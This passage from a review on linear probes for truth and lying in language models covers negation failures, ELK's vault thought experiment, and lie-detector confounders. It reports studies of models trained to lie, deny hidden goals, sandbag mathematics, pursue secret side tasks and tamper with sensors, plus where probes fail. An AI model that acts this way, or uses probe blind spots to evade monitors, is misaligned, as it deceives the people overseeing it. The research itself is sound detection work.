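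Some adversarial examples don't depend on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Interference between features with overlapping directions is another possible cause. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and their claim requires only that some useful non-robust patterns exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust patterns into those that are accidents of the dataset and those that look meaningless alone but occur together with patterns people recognise.

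### Signal, noise and artefact

Buckner thinks the debate needs a third category, artefacts, besides signal and noise. An artefact helps with prediction, but the method of observation produced it. For example, a viewer can tell from a lens flare in a photograph where the light source was, but nothing in the scene had the flare's shape. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. On that route, the migraine's jagged pattern was a perfect sign of being in the forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

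A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us, and these contrasts may matter when a bird chooses a mate. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on its purpose. A film director who adds lens flares for effect wouldn't want an editor to remove them as errors.

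Buckner proposes a three-part theory of artefacts to tell the two apart. Researchers would classify the patterns and find out which design choices produce each type. They would look for the same pattern with several methods, since a pattern that appears regardless of method is less likely to come from the method. They would also manipulate the pattern to see whether the thing it predicts changes. For instance, medication can stop the migraine without changing the trees.

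Li and colleagues' experiment amounts to a test of the second kind, and it counts against the non-robust patterns. Changing only the architecture gives a different result, because adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another. As Buckner anticipates, a researcher who doesn't know which design choices produce a pattern also doesn't know which ones to vary when looking for independent confirmation.

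### From classifiers to feature labels

The precedent applies most directly to probes, because they are classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested harm probes that flagged "How to make a bread" because of its phrasing. These probes had learned a shortcut in the 2020 review's sense. If every malicious training prompt has the same style, a probe can lower its training error by using the style, as the X-ray network did with the hospital. Even without such a cue, a probe with 4,096 weights and 400 examples is underspecified, so its final weights depend partly on the training procedure.

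SAE latents need a different comparison because they are not trained to match labels. Instead, the labeller generalises from limited data, and may prefer a rule that comes naturally to people over the one the latent follows. The latent may also depend on chance. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features. By Buckner's second test, a latent that appears in only one of several runs is more likely to be an artefact of the SAE.

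Shortcuts and mislabelled features differ most in where a failure shows. A shortcut affects the model's answers, so someone who knows the right answers can catch it by changing the inputs, as in HANS. A mislabelled feature may not affect the answers. For example, a model could answer every question about a pesticide data sheet sensibly while its "harm" feature fires throughout, and a researcher would have to read the feature's activation to find the false alarm.

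A classifier can also rely on a shortcut when the feature involved is labelled correctly. For example, an image classifier may use a "grass" feature to recognise cows, and so fail on a cow at the beach. The accurate label helps to expose the shortcut, provided that researchers also check whether the feature affects the answer.

Biderman and colleagues describe 2025 research that connects models' internal mechanisms to shortcuts. The researchers trained hundreds of small language models and found that certain attention patterns, which govern how a model moves information between words, correlated with the models' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This evidence comes from small models, and a correlation alone doesn't show that the attention patterns caused the behaviour.

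They recommend treating an interpretation as a prediction about new conditions. The researcher changes the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts should fail, then checks whether the model behaves as predicted. For a harm probe, that means testing harmful requests in harmless-sounding language and harmless requests worded like threats. If the probe has learned only the style, it will misclassify both groups.

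## Truth probes across statement types and tasks

Truth probes are easier to check than harm probes, at least on sentences such as "Paris is in France", so researchers have learned in some detail where truth probes keep working and where they fail.

### From new topics to the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by substituting a value from elsewhere in the same table, for example changing hydrogen's atomic number to 34. They then trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with one language model and 83% with another.

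This test changed the topic of the sentences but not their form, and most were short affirmative statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with statements containing "not", accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to the literature review in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the reason in the activations of LLaMA-2 models. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Directions also aligned in a larger model. True and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in one direction in the 13-billion-parameter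 model, and statements that one number is smaller than another separated in the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

They suggested that the activations contain two features. One correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while the other correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Their example of the second is "close association", as between Beijing and China. "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both mention closely associated places, but only the first is true. If all the training statements are affirmative, a probe can use either feature and get every example right.

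### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a simple model of the activations:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The contribution of the general truth direction $t_G$ depends only on whether the statement is true. The contribution of the polarity direction $t_P$ has opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements with the same truth value.

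Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1.5)$. True affirmative statements then lie at $(1, 1.5)$ from the mean and false ones at $(-1, -1.5)$, so a probe trained on them points along $(1, 1.5)$. The table compares this probe's scores with those of a probe along $t_G$.

| Statement | Position relative to the mean | Score along (1, 1.5) | Score along (1, 0) |
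|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −1.5) | 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1.5) | −1 + 2.25 = 1.25 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe gets every negated statement backwards, so its AUROC on them is 0. In general, when the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity direction $t_P$ are at right angles, the probe's score for a true negated statement is $\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$, so it classifies the statement correctly if $t_G$ is longer and incorrectly if $t_P$ is longer.

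Under this model, a training set with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should fix the problem, because the polarity parts cancel in the average. The true statements average $(1, 0)$ and the false ones $(-1, 0)$, so the difference between these averages points along $t_G$.

The product $\tau p$ is 1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, which are the statements that are true once any "not" is removed. Among affirmative statements, "true" and "true once any 'not' is removed" apply to the same statements, just as "green" and "grue" apply to the same emeralds examined so far.

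In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. The AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but probes in the middle layers transferred well.

The lengths of the two directions changed roughly as this explanation requires. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes only one stage of the model's processing. The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative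 statements from layer 8 onwards, so a researcher who checked only those would have seen no sign of the change.

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector that separates the two directions. After training on simple statements, it classified about 94% of replies correctly in 52 scenarios where a language model had a reason to lie. Ordinary logistic regression scored 79%, according to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*. A commenter on the summary asked whether the general direction might itself be a mixture that fails under some untested change, such as a switch to French. One of the researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out, though the direction had worked on new topics, new statement types and the lying scenarios.

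### Counting, arithmetic and the model's own answers

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. One set of statements listed two cities and said how many were in a given country, and another set listed five. A probe trained on the two-city lists was nearly perfect on new two-city lists but had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the five-city lists. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on sums with three.

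These failures differ from the one with negation, where the distinction between true and false was present but the probe reversed it. Here, even a probe trained on five-city lists reached only about 0.75 on new lists of the same length, so there was much less for any linear probe to find. The language model may not have finished counting by the end of the sentence.

The wording around a statement also affects truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions changed substantially. Probes trained on arithmetic then transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities, which they had not done without the question. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie,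 but poorly to longer formats.

Azizian and colleagues studied a different label, whether a language model's own answer to a question was correct. They trained probes on seven question sets, and AUROCs usually fell substantially when they tested a probe on another set. The main exception was three sets of general-knowledge questions, where probes trained on one set worked on the others. Probes trained on biology or mathematics questions transferred poorly.

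The probes also seemed to point in different directions. The cosine similarity of two probes is 1 when their weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs, which the researchers describe as near-orthogonal. That description is a little strong, because two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so probes with a similarity of 0.3 would still have a good deal in common.

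A more informative comparison weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It explains transfer better than it forecasts it, though, because computing it requires a probe already trained on the new domain.

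### From false statements to lies

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Researchers usually treat an answer as a language model's belief if the model gives it consistently when the prompt doesn't encourage a different one. A lie detector therefore needs to track mismatches between what a model asserts and what it believes, and falsehood is only an approximate sign of these.

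Ying and colleagues tested how well truth probes generalize to lies in Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote true and false statements covering definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They also included two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In "expectation-inverted" lies, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

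Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it usually ranked them backwards.

The labels may explain part of that inversion. In the expectation-inverted data, the literally true statements are the lies, so a probe that learned literal truth from that data would rank ordinary facts the wrong way round. But the labels can't explain all of it, because probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on these lies, and they would have scored close to 0 if only the sign had changed.

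The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant also affected the result. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. A label checked on one version of a model may therefore fit the next version less well.

All these lies came from prompting. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared prompted lies with lies that a model had learned in training. They prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew. Four detectors all tended to work better on more capable models.

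The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of inventing citations. For example, a model trained to assume a female user chose feminine endings when translating into French, then denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The table shows the median scores of the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies judged honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

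| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The two measures fell by different amounts because only balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. On the trained lies, the probe on the reply still ranked a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy at that threshold was barely better than guessing.

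The probe on the reply also did little better than guessing when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. Training was therefore not the only cause of that probe's failure. The "did you lie?" probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on these prompted lies, so its drop on lies the model was trained to tell probably came from the training.

### The FIBS dataset

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem with broader training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from ordinary chats to long records of AI agents using tools. They labelled each transcript by whether the model's final reply states something that the rest of the transcript shows to be false, such as a misreport of a tool's output. These labels don't require evidence about what a particular model believes.

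About three-quarters of the transcripts came from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up could be honest or deceptive, so "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and honest in others, and a probe can't do well by learning the word. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

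To score a new transcript, they added a follow-up question and ran the probe twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" written in as the model's reply. The score was the difference between the two readings, which removes any bias that the context adds to both.

The probes did well on tasks unlike most of the training data. In SHADE-Arena, AI agents do an ordinary job while some also pursue a secret side task. The best probe detected steps serving the side task with an AUROC of 0.987, versus 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The probes' scores were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of it.

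Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes for hidden goals on eight models, seven that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie and one of their own. The probes had to distinguish false denials of a model's real goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two trained to hide the user's gender. These results suggest that narrow training caused much of the earlier failure.

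These results are weaker evidence that such probes are needed. A simple baseline is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe.

The remaining failures are harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users, with about the same rate of false alarms. The researchers suggest that the model's persona with free users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

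They give a similar explanation for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The AUROC was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but it counts a probe's misses as correct negatives, so it needs independent evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cross-checked the mathematics case with another tool that reads activations. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection.

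### Lies and honest denials in the same words

A direction can separate lies from honest replies by their wording alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four open models. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions although other tests show that they know them. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies are not. Flagging every denial, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

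The researchers had the model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between its average activations in the two roles. They expected this "persona direction" to detect lying in general. When they built it from characters who deny or admit knowledge, the direction flagged 88% of the lies in the dataset and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. "Denies knowing something" would describe this direction more accurately than "lie".

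They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, three persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. This is not clearly better than random directions, whose central 95% of scores extended up to 0.733.

To capture the model's knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues wrote 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denials after both sets. The difference between the two sets' average activations gave a "knowledge direction", which scored 0.793 on the identical replies. On the model Mistral it scored 0.840, compared with up to 0.755 for random directions. Its score was just above the random range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so the topic may account for some of the signal.

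### One truth direction or several

There are two competing explanations for these results. One is that language models represent truth along a single general direction, and probes trained on narrow data learn something that only correlates with it. The other is that models have several local directions, each for one kind of truth, and people call them all "truth". VentureBeat's *Study finds LLMs can identify their own mistakes* quotes researchers who take the second view, writing that models have "multiple mechanisms, each corresponding to different notions of truth".

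Ying and colleagues' best evidence for a general direction is that a probe trained on all their domains together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. But such a probe could exist without any shared direction. Suppose that each domain $i$ has its own truth direction $u_i$, at right angles to all the others. A probe trained on $k$ domains can point along the sum $w = u_1 + \dots + u_k$. For a statement from one of these domains, truth then contributes

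$$w \cdot (\tau u_i) = \tau \|u_i\|^2$$

to the score. This has the right sign in every domain used for training, and in a new domain the contribution is zero. Azizian and colleagues found something that fits this account. A probe trained on all seven of their question sets did about as well as one made by adding up seven separately trained probes.

After removing the general directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues could still find local ones, which worked in one domain and were close to guessing in the others. Pushing the activations along most of the local directions made a smaller model slightly more confident in correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly less confident. They suggest that a general direction may be a combination of local ones that is useful for monitoring a model but doesn't drive its answers.

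A better test is to train a probe on many domains and try it on one left out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh, performance dropped substantially. On Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on a sixth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found good transfer after training on more than 40 datasets. The FIBS probes also transferred well from 28 families of transcripts to sabotage by AI agents.

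Training probes on broad data therefore recovers something that several kinds of lie share, and it recovers more as the data become more varied. This supports a general component over purely local directions. The probes still have to be tested on each kind of lie outside the training data, since the same probes can score 0.99 on one hidden goal and 0.81 on another.

Some of the disagreement also comes from using "truth" for different labels. Azizian and colleagues labeled whether a model's answer was correct, Poulis and colleagues whether a sentence was true, and Hollinsworth and colleagues whether a model had said something it believed to be false. A model that sincerely gives the wrong date for a battle has said something false without lying. A probe that doesn't flag that answer has missed a falsehood but has made no mistake as a lie detector.

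## Two labels that agree on every training example

A lie is not the same as a false statement, but a training set may contain no example where the two labels differ. A probe fitted to that set could have learned either one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how much can depend on which of two such labels a network learns.

### The vault and its two reporters

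An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. A video can look good because the actions keep the diamond safe, or because they replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so its activations must contain information about it.

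To get that information, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the scene into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. People can always tell what happened in the training scenes, so the two reporters give the same answers there and get the same scores. If the system later tampers in a way that people can't detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contained mistakes, the simulator would copy them and score higher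 than the translator.

More varied training scenes seem the natural cure. Christiano and colleagues worked through three ways of getting them, and each time they could describe a bad reporter that would survive:

- A person plans the tampering and then labels the scene, using knowledge that an observer lacks. This exposes a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick people could think of.
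- AI assistants teach people more about the vault, so that they can set harder scenes. A reporter could match the best understanding people reach this way and still miss tampering that relies on something beyond it.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", and then people can't use it to answer the question.

Another approach is to keep the same data and change what training rewards. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator's answers depend on details that people can't see. A bad reporter could get the same reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider.

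These are worst-case arguments, in which one conceivable failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. So they don't show which reporter ordinary training would produce.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one an AI system considers most probable. In the paper's formal model, training rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may still end up simulating the evaluator, provided that the training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another.

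Their example is an AI system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. "Correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" agree unless the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The result about perfect feedback follows almost directly from assuming that the training method favors neither honest systems nor simulators, and so may produce either. Real training does favor some rules, since it tends to find them before others. The theorem shows that correct labels alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often a real network would learn the wrong label.

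### Probes on models that answer as Alice or as Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, they trained the models to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

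They then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where "the correct answer" and "the answer the model will give" are the same label. On Bob's prompts, where the two labels differ, probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer. The researchers measured this against a floor, the score of a probe trained to follow Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the two. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it closed 75%, which corresponds to an average AUROC of a little under 0.8.

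A probe can learn the more useful of two labels even when its training data don't favour that label. Probes on later layers were less predictable. The researchers changed the base models as little as possible when they taught them Bob's errors. This may have preserved more of the original knowledge than long training to mislead people would.

### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the two labels are exact opposites on the test cases. The prompt gives a language model a secret flag, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival. It replies with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter is coming.

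| User | Secret flag (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher fits one probe to the truth and another to the prescribed answer, using only ally trials, where the two labels always match. Both fits use the same activations and labels, so they produce the same weights, and the two probes give identical scores on any given trial. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

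The researcher now tests the probe on rival trials. Let $s_1$ be its score on a random rival trial where the flag is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the flag is 0. As a truth detector, the probe should score flag-1 trials higher. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The prescribed answer to a rival is 1 when the flag is 0, so the positive and negative cases change places:

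$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One score is higher than the other or the two are equal, so these probabilities cover every case, and

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

An AUROC near 0 for truth is therefore the same finding as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on the game until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. Across three training runs, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the final layer, which means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for truth in all three runs.

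Anyone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the training had erased the truth from the model's activations or taught the model to hide it. Jayabahu notes that published truth and deception probes with AUROCs of about 0.37 could be read the same way, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused those results. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements show a similar inversion when tested on negated ones, where the word "not" has the effect that the user's role has here.

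When two labels agree on every training example, the examples don't determine which label a probe will follow. Two other models learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the flag was. On these models, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth at the final layer, although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. In the models where the final-layer probe inverted, Jayabahu found earlier layers where an ally-fitted probe predicted the truth perfectly. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' results for middle layers.

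In a further experiment, Jayabahu used 15 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, without changing the model. For each of 14 wordings, he compared a probe fitted on that wording's ally trials with a probe fitted only on the fifteenth wording. Under one of the 14 wordings, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

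Across all 14 wordings, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the unchanged probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. A researcher who refitted the probe each time could easily have concluded that some wordings suppress the truth inside the model. Refitting worked better, however, when Jayabahu moved a probe fitted on allies and rivals to a version of the game where the model had to work out the flag. The moved probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

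Jayabahu lists several limits. The experiments use one game with one-letter answers. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe had about 350, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. More ally trials couldn't have separated the labels, but they might have changed which label the probe followed.

The prompt also states the flag, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it. In the harder version, the prompt instead gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for computing the flag from them. A probe fitted on both roles in that version was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models reliably deceived rivals in that version.

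A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### Lie detectors and personas

Many more than two labels could fit a working lie detector. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three language models. For each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions, each model gave an honest answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one while playing one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

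On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. The test was too easy because honest answers always followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones always followed a persona prompt, so a probe that detected only the persona would have scored perfectly.

The researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so a model told to be a conspiracy theorist appears to have said in one case that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it. The score of Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Two other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, while another fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

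The false answer now has two other properties that usually belong to honest ones. It is the reply the model would be more likely to write, and it follows the instructions in the prompt. To study such confounders separately, the researchers built three datasets in which each one runs against truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model reads a long quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right ones earn nothing. By the last question, the wrong answer is the more likely one.
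- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The honest reply is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false reply is "[11]", which follows it.

The table shows the AUROCs of five probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The new probe, which the team designed, is in the last row.

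| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
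| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the hardest test. Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on it, except one that ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. The researchers suggest that because developers train chat models to be honest, a model that lies usually breaks a rule, and a probe may learn to detect the rule-breaking.

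Whether an AUROC of 0.328 counts as a failure depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. After a persona's prompt, each honest answer contradicts the persona and each false one agrees with it, so the AUROCs under the two definitions again sum to one. The "did you lie?" probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.672 at detecting statements the persona would reject. The researchers used the assistant's beliefs as the standard for safety reasons, since a user gets the same false information whether or not the model is playing a persona.

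### Training on examples where the labels disagree

The new probe's training data began with true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Half of the statements contained "not". The researchers added questions that came with instructions to answer incorrectly. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest, although it is disobedient and far less likely. A probe that detected obedience or likelihood instead of honesty would have made mistakes on these examples.

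The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because the training data separated those same confounders from truth. The 0.976 on personas is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. A similar probe trained without the orders to answer wrongly scored 0.885 on personas and 0.105 on compliance.

On all three models, the probe scored lowest on a fictional persona. When both answers came after the persona's prompt, the probe scored 0.892 on Llama for the wizard from the Harry Potter books and only 0.693 on Gemma 3, where the average over all personas was 0.900. The researchers suggest that a model's information about a fictional world that appears often in its training text may be entangled with its information about the real world.

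This method needs enough examples in which the labels disagree, and these can be hard to collect. Many lie probes learn from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie. The candidate labels are "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied". Suppose a model lies at a rate $d_h$ after the honest prompt and $d_d$ after the deceptive one, and each prompt appears equally often. Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree on a fraction

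$$\gamma = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - d_h) + d_d\bigr]$$

of the trials. In his game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time after one honest prompt and 68.8% of the time after the matching deceptive one, so the labels agreed on about 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both prompts every time. The labels were then identical, and collecting more trials would not have helped. If they agree on 99% of trials, a researcher needs about 2,500 trials to get 25 in which they disagree.

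Removing one confounder can also leave another in place. The training data for Cooney and colleagues' probe included prompts to lie and then either confess or deny it. Liars therefore gave both answers to "Did you lie?", so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". It still failed the compliance test on Llama. Al Zami and colleagues used identical denials for their knowledge direction, which removed the reply's wording as a cue. But a text classifier could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a later set of matched pairs.

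The clearest example is the "did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4, which scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, and 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt. It scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. A researcher who had thought of only the first three confounders would have had good reason to trust the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found.

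The probe may pick up whether the statement fits the role the model is playing. On Llama, the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserting replies that the model would not have written is not enough to cause the failure. The Nora test might not catch this confounder, because it introduces one odd belief and leaves the rest of the model's role unchanged.

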